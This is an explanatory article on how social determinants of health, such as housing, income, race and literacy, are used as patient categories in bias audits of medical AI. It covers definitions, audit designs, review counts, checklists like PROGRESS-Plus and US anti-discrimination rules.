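# Social determinants of health as categories in bias audits of medical AI

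## What social determinants of health are and how bias audits use them

Social determinants of health are the non-medical conditions of a person's life, such as income, housing and education, that affect health. Bias audits of medical artificial intelligence (AI) now use them to group patients. A bias audit is a planned test of whether a system's outputs or errors differ between categories of patient. The system may estimate a patient's risk of an event, such as a return to hospital, or it may be a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that answers medical questions in prose. Each variable on which the audit compares patients is an attribute (such as housing status), and each value of an attribute is a category (such as "unhoused").

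### The definition and the five domains

The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Social determinants of health* (2025) gives the usual definition. It defines the determinants as "the conditions in which people are born, grow, work, live and age", together with the wider forces that shape daily life, such as economic policy, social norms and political systems. A damp flat and the housing policy behind it are both determinants under this definition, though only the flat is likely to appear in a patient's record. WHO also describes a social gradient, in which people's health is worse the lower their income, the fewer their years of schooling and the more deprived their area. Because health changes along the whole gradient rather than dropping at a poverty line, an audit that sorts patients into "poor" and "not poor" misses differences within each group.

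Auditors need a list of determinants, and the WHO definition is too broad to provide one. Healthy People 2030, the US government's health goals for the decade, comes closer. The Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP), which runs it, groups the determinants into five domains in its *Social Determinants of Health Literature Summaries*. The examples below are the topics ODPHP chose for infographics in *Healthy People News and Events*, and the goals follow the wording on Utah HEAL's *Social Determinants of Health* page.

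| Domain | Healthy People 2030 goal | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic stability | Steady incomes that let people meet their health needs | Employment |
| Education access and quality | Helping children and adolescents do well in school | Early childhood education |
| Health care access and quality | Access to comprehensive, high-quality care | Access to health services |
| Neighborhood and built environment | Surroundings that promote health and safety | Access to healthy food |
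| Social and community context | More social and community support | Civic participation, such as voting |

Housing can fall under more than one domain in the table. The textbook chapter *Social Determinants of Health and Vulnerable Populations* puts housing instability under economic stability, with unemployment, food insecurity and poverty, but the physical state of a home fits better under the built environment. Auditors who use an attribute called "housing" have to specify which of the two they mean. They should also record the date they took their list, because ODPHP's site has carried a notice that a court ordered the health department to restore the version of January 29, 2025, and that the site's content may still change.

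### From social position to living conditions

An older and more detailed WHO scheme separates living conditions from the social structures that distribute them unequally. Solar and Irwin (2010) set it out in *A Conceptual Framework for Action on the Social Determinants of Health*, written for WHO's commission on the subject. The scheme starts with a society's labour market, schools, welfare state and political institutions, which sort people into social positions. The main markers of position are income, education, occupation, social class, gender and race or ethnicity. Solar and Irwin call the institutions and positions together the structural determinants.

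Social position then shapes the intermediary determinants, which affect health more directly. These include material circumstances (housing, neighbourhood, working conditions, and money for food and warm clothes), psychosocial circumstances (such as debt or a lack of support), behaviour, biology and the health system. People in lower positions meet more harmful conditions, are more vulnerable to them, and suffer worse consequences when they become ill. Illness can also worsen a person's position and circumstances. For example, a cleaner who left school early and earns little may rent a damp flat that worsens their asthma. If the asthma then makes them miss shifts, they may lose the flat.

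Because the chain links the fifteen attributes, an audit can count one problem twice. If a model misses more high-risk patients among people with low incomes and also among people in bad housing, the two gaps may have the same cause. It is easier to overlook the opposite mistake of comparing rich and poor patients only within the same type of housing, which removes any part of the income gap that arises through housing. Solar and Irwin count the health system as a determinant, so a hospital's risk model is arguably one too, because it affects who gets care.

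The boundary between the two levels has moved over time. In its *World report on social determinants of health equity*, WHO (2025) lists economic systems, social infrastructure, structural discrimination, conflict, climate change and digitalization as structural, and puts housing, work, food, transport and social connection under the conditions of daily life. Education appears in both places, which is reasonable because an adult's completed schooling marks a social position, while a child's school is part of the child's daily life. As a result, nobody can tell which level an attribute belongs to from its name alone.

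### Determinant, protected attribute, clinical risk factor

Audits routinely put demographic traits and social conditions on one list. KAISEN, an audit procedure for clinical risk models (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), has fifteen "social-determinant" attributes, including race, sex and age as well as insurance and income. Combining them doesn't affect the arithmetic, which is the same for every attribute, but it causes problems when someone has to interpret a gap between groups.

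A determinant is a cause of health or illness, such as bad housing. A protected attribute is one on which some law forbids discrimination, and the list varies by country. US federal law, for instance, prohibits racial discrimination by hospitals that take federal money, but has no general equivalent for housing status. A clinical risk factor is a fact about the patient, such as smoking or high blood pressure, that changes the probability of a disease or outcome and that a clinician may properly use.

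An attribute can be both a social determinant and clinically relevant. Homelessness is an example, because a homeless patient may have no refrigerator in which to store a supply of insulin. A chatbot that raises the storage problem is responding to the patient's circumstances, but one that assumes the patient will not take the insulin is guessing at their behavior from their housing status.

A medical system can go wrong by ignoring a difference between the sexes or by assuming one between races. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a score for ranking liver transplant candidates that relies on creatinine, a waste product measured in blood to judge kidney function. Women typically have less creatinine than men, but the score applied one standard to both sexes, so it underestimated women's kidney problems and lowered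 their chance of a transplant. *The indispensability of race in medicine* (Lorusso and Bacchini, 2023) recounts how kidney formulas multiplied Black patients' estimated function by about 1.16 or 1.21, on the presumption that they had more muscle. This made their kidneys appear healthier and delayed diagnosis and referral for transplant. Lung-function machines similarly lowered the "normal" reading for Black patients by 10% to 15%.

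Requiring that a model's output never vary with a protected attribute would be wrong for the liver score, but accepting every correction supported by a statistical association would have meant keeping the kidney formula.

### Whether race is a determinant

The official lists differ on race. Solar and Irwin include race/ethnicity among the structural determinants, although the box in their diagram is labeled "Ethnicity (racism)". ODPHP's *Social Determinants of Health* has an entry for "Racism, discrimination, and violence" but none for race. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, on its own *Social Determinants of Health* page, adapted the WHO definition and named racism among the wider forces. WHO's world report includes both racism, as a form of structural discrimination, and race/ethnicity, as a marker of social position.

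The writers in this dispute disagree about what the race recorded in a patient's record stands for, and about whether it makes sense to call what it stands for a cause. None of them defends race as a biological division of humanity.

On one view, recorded race is a marker of exposure to racism, and racism is the determinant. The epidemiologist Camara Jones argued for this view in *"Race," Racism, and the Practice of Epidemiology* (2001). She wrote that race is only a rough proxy for class, since most poor Americans are White. It is also a rough proxy for culture, since "Black" covers both a new arrival from Ethiopia and a family from the rural South, and it captures genetic variation no better. Yet race predicts health in the United States very well. Her explanation is that the race recorded in a study is the same one a taxi driver or police officer sees, so it measures how society treats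 a person. Jones observed that she would count as Black in the United States, White in Brazil and "colored" in South Africa, and guessed that if she lived in any of the three long enough, her health would come to match that of her assigned group.

Some evidence supports the guess made in that thought experiment. Braveman and Parker Dominguez (2021), in *Abandon "Race." Focus on Racism*, cite a survey that recorded both how people identified themselves and how others usually classified them. Among people who identified as Black, Hispanic or multiracial, those whom others usually classified as White were more likely to report good health. This fits the marker view well, though people who are taken for White may also differ in income or neighbourhood. Braveman and Parker Dominguez would replace the word "race" with "ethnic group" but keep collecting the data. Much of Europe gave up both the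 word and the data after the Second World War, and in their view it now lacks the figures needed to track racism's effects on health.

Lorusso and Bacchini defend the use of race as a category. They agree that human races do not exist, but argue that the concept is still needed, just as nobody can explain why some 50,000 people were burned at the stake in Europe without the concept of a witch. They oppose replacing race with more specific variables such as income, air pollution or housing. A study of pollution alone, they argue, would show that dirty air causes asthma but not why Black people breathe more of it. They add that an association between race and health remains after researchers control for socioeconomic status. Unlike the pollution argument, this one depends on how well studies measure status. If the measures are crude, it is weaker than it looks, because some of the remaining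 association is due to unmeasured poverty.

Researchers also disagree about whether race can be called a cause. Many epidemiologists define a cause as something one could in principle change, and nobody can change a person's race while holding the rest of that person's life fixed. Others reply, according to the summary in *Racism Counterfactuals in Health Research* (2025), that this objection itself treats race as biological and innate. The educational note *Types of causes* addresses the parallel case of sex. It says that sexism is what one would try to change, but that sex is still a cause if the outcome would have differed had the person's sex been different. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* calls the whole controversy "something of a storm in a teacup". It holds that race can be called a cause, and that care is needed only when someone puts a number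 on the effect.

The two camps differ less over audits than they seem to, because Jones, Braveman and Parker Dominguez, and Lorusso and Bacchini all want race recorded. Their shared premise also affects how to read the results. If income is partly a consequence of how society treats a racial group, an auditor who adjusts a racial gap for income removes part of the effect being studied. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* calls this overcontrolling. It is safer to report the unadjusted gap first, with any adjusted figure beside it.

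### The two kinds of audit

A subgroup audit compares a model's errors across groups of real patients in existing records. For example, a hospital might use a model to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge, and arrange nurse visits and early appointments for those it flags. An auditor could take 10,000 past discharges, look up which patients returned, and group the patients by housing. The figures in this example are invented.

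| | Stable housing | Unstable housing | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Returned within 30 days | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Returned, but the model had not flagged them | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Flagged, but did not return | 450 | 10 | 460 |
| Correct predictions | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Returning patients missed | 20% | 60% | 24% |

The model is right 93% of the time in each group, yet it misses three times as large a share of returning patients among those who lack stable housing as among those who have it. Accuracy counts every patient equally, and nine in ten patients never come back, so most of the score comes from people who needed no help. In the smaller group, patients without stable housing, the model raises very few false alarms, which offsets the patients it misses. Missing a patient is worse than raising a false alarm because, as Roy and colleagues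 point out, a missed patient goes home without support and an infection may go unnoticed, while a false alarm uses up a nurse's time. The section "Measuring gaps in a risk model's errors" discusses the choice among error measures.

This can happen even if housing status is not one of the model's inputs. For example, the model may rely on the number of earlier visits, and people without a stable home may have made fewer. An audit that finds the gap does not by itself show what caused it.

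In a counterfactual audit, the auditor gives a model the same case several times and changes only how the patient is described. Suppose the case is a 54-year-old smoker who has had forty minutes of chest pressure that spreads to the left arm. When the auditor asks what should happen next, the chatbot recommends an ambulance. The auditor then adds the word "homeless", and the chatbot suggests a drug screen and a visit to a walk-in clinic in the morning. The word probably caused the change, since nothing else in the case is different. The auditor still has to run each version repeatedly, because language models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt.

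The design is older than chatbots. Jones mentioned trials that varied the patient's race in a case presentation, and classed them as experiments on *reactions* to race. The design also avoids the objection that race can't be studied as a cause because nobody can reassign a living person's race. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* notes that some researchers regard reassigning a fictitious patient's race as a well-defined intervention. But the result is narrower, because the edited case tests the model's response to a word. A person who has really been homeless for five years differs from a housed patient in diet, sleep, earlier treatment and much else in the record, and the edited case includes none of these differences.

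Liu and colleagues classify the subgroup comparison as "performance-based" group fairness and the edited case as "counterfactual-based" individual fairness. Both labels appear in the technical literature.

An accuracy figure can hide the chatbot's problem even more completely than it hid the readmission model's. An ordinary test set contains each case only once, so there is no second version to compare. Even if auditors run both versions, the total score may not change. If adding the word "homeless" changes ten answers out of a hundred from right to wrong and another ten from wrong to right, the score stays the same, but twenty patients have received different advice because of that word. Scoring only the diagnosis can also miss the problem, because a chatbot that names a heart attack in both versions gets full marks even if it sends only one of the two patients to hospital that night.

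## Which attributes audits usually cover

Every audit starts from a list of attributes. Race and sex are the most common, followed by age, and few published audits cover much else.

### Counts from the reviews

Liu and colleagues did the largest count, searching five databases and keeping 467 papers on fairness in clinical AI. Of these, 261 (55.9%) dealt with race or ethnicity, 241 (51.6%) with sex or gender, and 141 (30.2%) with age. The shares overlap because one paper can cover several attributes. Thirty-two papers specified no attribute, mostly because they used notions of fairness that don't require one. Without those papers, the share for race or ethnicity rises to 60%.

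Socioeconomic status was the fourth most common attribute, followed by skin tone, location, health condition, language, the institution that treated the patient, and education. Skin tone ranked this high because it was popular in skin cancer research, and location because it was popular in infectious disease research. Marital status and lifestyle each appeared in at least three papers. Religion, sexual orientation, and eye color each appeared in one.

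Two smaller reviews are narrower in scope. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (Sasseville, Ouellet and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 studies, 15 of them American, that tried to reduce bias in primary care models. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025) covers 24 studies of language models published up to July 2024.

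| Attribute | Liu and colleagues: 467 papers | Sasseville and colleagues: 17 studies | *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities*: 24 studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race or ethnicity | 261 (56%) | 12 (71%) | 11 (46%) |
| Sex or gender | 241 (52%) | 10 (59%) | 16 (67%) |
| Age | 141 (30%) | 7 (41%) | 2 (8%) |
| Socioeconomic status | Fourth most common | 5 (29%) | 2 (8%) |
| Disability | Not named | 1 (6%) | 1 (4%) |
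| Sexual orientation | 1 (0.2%) | 0 | 1 (4%) |

The single entries for disability and sexual orientation in the last column come from the same study, which also tested GPT-3.5 on age and socioeconomic status.

The language-model studies rarely cover age. One plausible reason is that age is also a clinical risk factor, which makes it hard to vary in a counterfactual audit. Changing a chest-pain patient's age from 70 to 30 makes a heart attack much less likely, while changing "Black" to "White" leaves the medical problem the same. An auditor who varies age therefore has to decide how much of the change in the model's answer is medically justified.

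*Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies and found much the same skew, with race and gender again the most frequent attributes. It cites four studies for age, two for socioeconomic status, and one each for disability and language. It probably shares studies with the 24-study review, so the two counts can't simply be added.

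The search for that review ended in January 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. *Fairness or Fallacy?* (Mudassir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is a newer mapping exercise covering 23 papers on disease detection from 2015 to 2026, but its research questions concern topics such as diseases, methods and venues, not which patient attributes the papers tested.

Individual audits from 2026 suggest that the old pattern persists. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) compares GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen on race and sex only. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) tests three models, including GPT-5, on published radiology cases in eight versions, which combine four racial or ethnic categories with two sexes. Some broader audits appeared in the same year, so these two don't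 establish a trend. Still, *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) describes social determinants as "underexplored" in work on language-model bias, and the counts support that description.

### What the counts hide

All the figures for "sex or gender" merge two attributes. Liu and colleagues combined them, as they did race and ethnicity, because the papers often used the terms imprecisely. In the primary care review, none of the 17 studies distinguished biological sex from gender, and five mislabeled sex as "gender". A figure of 52% therefore doesn't show how many researchers tested a model on transgender patients. The 24-study review found almost no work on non-binary people. It also notes that the studies concentrated on gender identity and so may have missed medically legitimate sex differences, such as the creatinine difference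 behind the liver transplant score.

A study can also cover an attribute but test it with crude categories. Most of the primary care studies that covered race sorted patients into White and Black, or Black and non-Black. The second scheme puts Indigenous and White patients in the same category, so the test can't detect a gap between those two groups.

Sasseville and colleagues count two studies under place of residence. One sorted patients by whether they lived near the hospital, because someone who lives far away may be readmitted elsewhere, and that readmission would be missing from the first hospital's records. This is a sensible check on the data but a poor test of how a model treats rural patients. The other study added zip-code information to health records. A reader who saw only the count might assume that both studies had compared urban and rural patients.

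The count for language models has a different weakness because some of the studies involve no patients. The 24-study review includes studies of recommendation letters written by GPT-3.5, the adjectives that Spanish models use for men and women, and the advice that chatbots give to students with different names. These all count as evidence about gender or race, so the number of studies that varied a patient's sex is probably below 16.

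A search for "social determinants" and "bias" can also return papers that don't compare patients by social determinant. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes* has social determinants in its title and takes them from real patients' notes, but it uses them to measure gender bias. It doesn't compare housed patients with homeless ones, for example.

### How public datasets narrow the list

The skew toward race, sex and age comes largely from the data researchers can get. In the review by Liu and colleagues, 308 of the 467 papers (66%) analyzed only public datasets. A subgroup audit requires data on the relevant attribute for each patient, so auditors using a public dataset can compare only the categories that were recorded and released.

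Researchers also reuse the same few datasets. The review found 241 public datasets, but only 15 appeared in five or more papers. The table lists seven of those 15, with the attributes that papers tested on them.

| Dataset | Contents | Papers | Attributes tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV (tables) | Intensive care and other hospital records | 24 | Age, sex or gender, race or ethnicity, education, language, lifestyle, marital status, socioeconomic status |
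| ISIC | Images of skin lesions | 20 | Age, sex or gender, race or ethnicity, skin tone, health conditions |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 18 | Age, sex or gender, race or ethnicity, skin tone |
| MEPS | US survey of medical spending | 13 | Age, sex or gender, race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status |
| Heritage Health | Data from a prediction contest | 11 | Age, sex or gender |
| UCI Heart Disease | Records of heart patients | 8 | Age, sex or gender |
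| SEER | US cancer registry data | 7 | Age, sex or gender, race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status |

Papers compared groups by age and sex on all 15 datasets, by race on 11, by socioeconomic status on four, and by language and education on two each. No paper compared groups by disability, housing, religion or sexual orientation on any of the datasets. With the UCI heart data, an auditor can check whether a model does worse for older women, but not whether it does worse for poor women or Black women.

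Even these lists probably include attributes that some datasets don't record. Skin tone is listed for CheXpert, for example, although CheXpert consists of chest X-rays, which don't show skin color. This is probably because some papers used CheXpert together with a set of skin images, and the review listed each paper's attributes under every dataset the paper used. An auditor should check a dataset's own documentation before relying on such a list.

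Researchers often test fewer attributes than their data allow, so data supply doesn't fully explain which ones audits cover. *MedEqualizer* (2025) uses age, gender and race as protected attributes in MIMIC-III, in line with earlier fairness frameworks, although other researchers have compared MIMIC patients by language, education and marital status. The form of the data also matters. Papers that used the written notes in MIMIC instead of the tables specified only race and sex. Convention is probably one reason for these narrow choices, since a new method is easier to compare with an old one if both report the same groups on the same data.

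Audits that use private data don't necessarily cover more attributes. The company Anterior audited its own system for prior authorization, the process by which an insurer approves a treatment in advance. According to *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), sex and age were available for most of the 7,166 cases. Race and socioeconomic status were missing from a large share because the paperwork seldom mentions them, and insurers have little reason to ask whether a patient is poor.

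Roy and colleagues avoided the problem by generating artificial cohorts in which every patient had an income, a housing status and a level of social support. This let KAISEN cover 15 attributes, but its results describe how the audit procedure behaves and don't measure gaps in any real population.

Counterfactual audits often keep the categories of the health record, even though the auditor writes the patient's description and can type "homeless" as easily as "female". *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) describes a test of emergency triage, the decision about who needs care first, in which the researchers gave each case 12 descriptions from two sexes and six races. They chose the races to match the detail typical of electronic records. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) tested many groups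 beyond race and sex, but they too chose them partly by the availability of data in earlier research on health disparities. A group that health researchers have neglected is thus likely to be missing from the chatbot audit as well, even though including it would take only one more line of text.

### The lists in five recent audits

Audits that look beyond race and sex vary in design. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models*, added social attributes to medical questions and to notes for matching patients with clinical trials. Omar and colleagues added them to emergency cases. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese language models and noted that little work had looked beyond sex and race. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource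 Allocation by a Large Language Model*, had a model choose which of two patients should get a scarce service. The fifth list in the table is KAISEN's.

| Audit | Attributes | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ji and colleagues | Race, sex, low income, LGBT+ status, homelessness, illiteracy, disability, unemployment | 8 attributes |
| Omar and colleagues | Race or ethnicity, gender identity, sexual orientation, income, housing; also unemployed and student labels in the 2024 version | 32 versions of each case in the published audit |
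| Liu, Zheng and colleagues | Sex, ethnicity (Han or minority), education, income, health insurance | 5 attributes |
| Gandhi and Balas | Age, gender identity, race, physical presentation, occupation, connection to the institution's leaders, public visibility, donor status | 8 attributes |
| Roy and colleagues (KAISEN) | Race, sex, age, income, insurance, education, area deprivation, employment, food security, housing, transportation, rurality, language, disability, social support | 15 attributes |

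Race or ethnicity and sex or gender are the only attributes on all five lists. Income is on four, housing on three and disability on two. Only Ji and colleagues included literacy.

Omar and colleagues' 2024 preprint used 500 cases, with an unlabeled control and 23 labels that state a category outright, such as "unhoused patient". The published audit expanded to 1,000 cases, each in 32 versions, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026). UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* lists the audit's attributes as race, gender, sexuality, income and housing status. Other researchers have since applied the benchmark to OpenEvidence, a chatbot for physicians, using 20 labels, including "Black transgender women", which combines several categories (*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, 2026).

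The sizes in the last column of the table are hard to compare because some teams count attributes and others count versions of a case. Ji and colleagues split eight attributes into 20 labels, 12 of them racial. "Black" and "African American" are separate labels, as are "Asian", "East Asian" and "South Asian". Apart from race and sex, each attribute has only one label. Income, for example, has "low income" but no "high income", so it is hard to tell whether a model reacts to poverty or to any mention of money. Omar and colleagues used low, middle and high income, which lets a reader separate the two.

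Omar and colleagues made 32 versions of each case from a long list of labels. Liu, Zheng and colleagues also had 32, but from only five attributes with two categories each, because they wrote a version for every combination (2⁵ = 32). The number of combinations grows fast. Gandhi and Balas had seven attributes with three categories and one with four, which is only 25 categories but yields 3⁷ × 4 = 8,748 different patients. An auditor who wants to test every combination therefore has a good reason to keep the list of attributes short.

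Gandhi and Balas chose several attributes that are not on any standard list of determinants. They argued that earlier audits had concentrated on protected attributes and the conventional socioeconomic ones, while nobody knew much about how models respond to prestige. Hospital staff sometimes give donors and friends of the leadership better access. Their invented patients therefore differ in what they have given the institution (nothing, a small recurring gift or a major donation) and in how they look (professional, casual or disheveled). These attributes don't affect how sick a person is, and datasets that could support a subgroup audit would rarely include them.

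### Attributes that remain rare

Homelessness and sexual orientation were nearly absent from the older counts but are now fairly easy to find in audits of language models, while other attributes that were rare in those counts still are. Besides the lists in the table, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* mentions a triage audit that covered homelessness, insurance, language, psychiatric history and substance use, and another audit that varied names, pronouns and descriptors across 39 demographic groups in psychiatric cases.

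Few audits cover disability. It accounts for one study in each of the three smaller reviews and is on two of the five lists. Audits that do include it usually treat it as a single yes-or-no category. Ji and colleagues used the label "disabled", and KAISEN also has only two categories. Neither audit distinguishes a deaf patient who can't use a telephone helpline from a wheelchair user who can't reach a clinic, though the two have different problems.

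Audits cover literacy even less often. Several vary education instead, as Liu, Zheng and colleagues did with "primary school" and "university". Education and literacy are related, but someone who left school early may read well, and someone with a degree from abroad may struggle with a discharge letter in English. A gap between education levels in an audit's results is therefore weak evidence about literacy.

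Religion appeared in one of the 467 papers. None of the 17 primary care studies considered it, even though it is part of PROGRESS-Plus, the checklist of social characteristics that Sasseville and colleagues used to define diverse groups. The 24-study review describes one study that tested two older language models for religious and other biases. Religion is on none of the five lists in the table, although it can affect care directly, as when a patient refuses blood products or fasts while taking diabetes medication.

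Audits cover language somewhat more often. Two studies in the 24-study review examined it, and KAISEN includes it. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) varies the patient's home language and education in questions about drug side effects. It reports that the models sometimes based their reasoning on the language itself, for example by treating Arabic speakers as more prone to abdominal pain. This tests how a model responds to a fact about the patient, not whether it gives equally good advice when someone writes to it in Arabic. An audit that lists "language" should specify which of the two it means.

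Rural residence also exists as an attribute, but few researchers use it. KAISEN has three categories of rurality. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases* (2025) describes a simulation in which GPT-4 wrote 9,600 nursing care plans for 96 patient profiles that differed in sex, age, income, education and residence. Researchers who have only hospital records may find "location" in them, but the readmission study showed that this can mean distance from one particular building.

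Migration status is missing from all five lists, and none of the four reviews gives a count for it. Ethnicity and language are poor substitutes. A Spanish speaker in Texas may be a citizen whose family has lived there for generations, or may have arrived last month and be afraid to give a hospital an address. The nearest test comes from outside medicine. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how researchers measure stereotypes in language models, has items about labor migration but none about refugees or people without papers.

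*Lost in Translation* (2026) also shows what happens when an attribute matters in one country and the standard tests come from another. To cover caste, tribal affiliation and labor migration, its researchers had to write 21 new items, and at the time of publication a native speaker had checked them only in Hindi. Medical audits also reflect where they were developed. KAISEN's attributes come from the US government's health goals, and the primary care studies are almost all American, so Sasseville and colleagues call for work on groups such as Indigenous peoples in Canada. Liu, Zheng and colleagues replaced American racial categories with Han and minority ethnicity, which suits China better but groups dozens of distinct peoples together.

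## Choosing the attributes for an audit

It is better to choose attributes by starting from the decision that the system influences than by copying a published list, because the decision determines whom an error can hurt. Published lists reflect the data their authors had and the country they worked in.

### A procedure

1. State the decision. Write down who sees the system's output, when they see it, and what they do because of it.
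2. List the people an error could harm, and describe how their circumstances could lead to the error.
3. Compare the list with a checklist such as PROGRESS-Plus to find groups that are missing.
4. Add the attributes that the law protects in the place where the system operates.
5. Drop attributes that the audit cannot test.
6. Record each omission and the reason for it.

Roy and colleagues show how much the list of attributes depends on the decision a model informs. For three kinds of hospital model, they describe who uses it, what action each score triggers, and what harm follows from each type of error. A sepsis model alerts nurses and emergency teams to a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a patient whose case is missed can die within hours. Newborns are a clear concern because their normal vital signs differ sharply from those of the adults on whom developers mostly train such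 models. An audit that sorts patients into "under 65" and "65 and over" would not show how well the model works for newborns.

Intensive care doctors may use a model's prediction of death in hospital when they talk with a family about the goals of treatment, so a false alarm can bring on that conversation too early. Race belongs in an audit of such a model because the intensity of treatment at the end of life already differs by race. An auditor might add disability, since a doctor who underrates a disabled patient's quality of life may accept a prediction of death too readily.

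The auditor should write down these explanations before seeing any results. *Applying an equity lens to interventions* (O'Neill, Tabish and colleagues, 2014) gives the same advice to researchers who compare a treatment's effects across social groups, and warns against "data dredging". If a model is perfectly fair and an auditor runs twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one "significant" gap is 64%. An auditor who waits until after the tests to explain that gap can nearly always find an explanation that fits.

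Dropping attributes that cannot be tested is the riskiest part of the procedure, because hospitals often fail to record the groups they neglect. Auditors can sometimes still test an attribute by using a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for an unrecorded one. In *Equity and specific populations*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's reviews of medical evidence, Welch, Petkovic and colleagues (2024) ask reviewers to justify any proxy and report its limits. They mention a review of school meals that used children's nutritional status as a proxy for socioeconomic disadvantage.

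Literacy and other attributes that no record mentions can still go into a counterfactual audit of a chatbot.

### PROGRESS-Plus as a check for gaps

PROGRESS is an acronym for eight social factors by which health tends to differ. Evans and Brown introduced it in 2003. The equity methods group of Cochrane and the Campbell Collaboration, which reviews evidence on social policy, later endorsed it. The examples in the table come from O'Neill and colleagues.

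| Item | What it covers | Example of a health difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place of residence | Rural, urban or inner-city area, region, country | Rural areas have fewer family doctors |
| Race, ethnicity, culture, language | Background, including caste | In India, children from certain castes are less likely to be immunized |
| Occupation | Unemployment, informal work, unsafe work | Coal miners run a higher risk of injury or death at work |
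| Gender and sex | Biological differences and social roles | In Sweden, women from Arabic-speaking countries have less access to a family doctor |
| Religion | Affiliation, or the lack of one | Low immunization rates among the Amish lead to outbreaks |
| Education | Schooling, including that of parents | Children of less educated mothers have more and longer bouts of diarrhea |
| Socioeconomic status | Income, wealth, living standards | Poorer households own fewer malaria bed nets |
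| Social capital | Relationships, trust, civic participation, connections | Socially isolated people have death rates two to three times as high |

The "Plus" in PROGRESS-Plus covers other factors that may put people at a disadvantage. O'Neill and colleagues describe three groups: personal characteristics that attract discrimination, such as age and disability; features of a person's relationships, such as having parents who smoke; and temporary situations, such as having just left the hospital. Welch and colleagues also include sexual orientation in the first group.

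An audit limited to race, sex and age therefore does not cover six of the eight items, or language and disability. Social capital, the easiest of these to forget, includes connections that help a person get services, so it covers both the link to a hospital's leaders that Gandhi and Balas tested and the social support in KAISEN.

The checklist has no separate item for housing, literacy, insurance or migration status, so an auditor who goes through the acronym letter by letter could miss all four. O'Neill and colleagues do mention low health literacy as a barrier to care, and Welch and colleagues name migrants and homeless people among the groups a review might examine. The Healthy People 2030 domains are a useful second check because they cover housing and access to care.

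An audit does not have to test every factor on the list. O'Neill and colleagues call the factors prompts, because whether a factor brings disadvantage depends on the setting. Welch and colleagues say that assessing all of them is usually not feasible, and advise choosing with the intended beneficiaries and users in mind. For a hospital model, this means asking patients and ward staff which errors they worry about.

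### What laws and reporting standards name

In the United States, the most directly relevant law is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs. Under its federal regulation on "patient care decision support tools" (available in the eCFR), hospitals and other covered organizations must not use such tools to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these attributes, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

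The rule's definition of a tool covers both automated and non-automated methods that support clinical decisions, but not those for scheduling, staffing or medical coding, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. A model that predicts who will need a nurse after discharge is probably covered, while one that predicts missed appointments so that a clinic can double-book those slots may not be. An audit is one way to identify risk, but the rule does not prescribe particular steps, as a letter on AI from the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirms.

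The rule's required notice to patients treats primary language and limited English proficiency as part of national origin, so language belongs on a US list of attributes. Its general ban on discrimination covers "any combination" of the six attributes, which gives auditors a legal reason to test intersections. The six do not include income, housing or literacy. The duty to identify risky tools depends on their inputs, so it may not cover a model that uses insurance type and earlier visits but none of the six attributes. The ban still applies to such a model.

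The rule's printed text still lists gender identity under sex discrimination, but a federal court in Mississippi voided the gender-identity provisions in October 2025 and left the others in force, according to a Federal Register (2026) notice. In November 2026 the National Women's Law Center's *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration’s Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026) reported a further rule that narrows disability protections for people with gender dysphoria. These changes weaken the legal but not the clinical reason for testing how a model treats transgender patients.

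Some legal protection against racial discrimination has also been lost. In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI, the law that bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, even unintentionally. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination.

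LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, notes that the change removed a ban on "criteria or methods of administration" with discriminatory effects. A risk model fits that description well. LeadingAge adds that the change applies only to Title VI. However, the Section 1557 rule borrows some of its specific prohibitions from the Title VI regulations, so it is now less certain how far Section 1557 covers unintended racial gaps. Race stays on the list of attributes to audit either way, because racial discrimination is still banned and a gap can still serve as evidence of it.

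The US certification rule for health software came closer to listing social determinants. The 2024 version required certified software to show users whether certain decision support tools relied on race, ethnicity, language, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, date of birth, social determinants or health status. It did not require a comparison of errors across groups. In December 2025, HHS proposed removing such disclosure requirements. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) describes looser certification requirements that save developers money but leave health systems to vet clinical AI themselves. A hospital should therefore write any disclosure it needs into its contract with the vendor.

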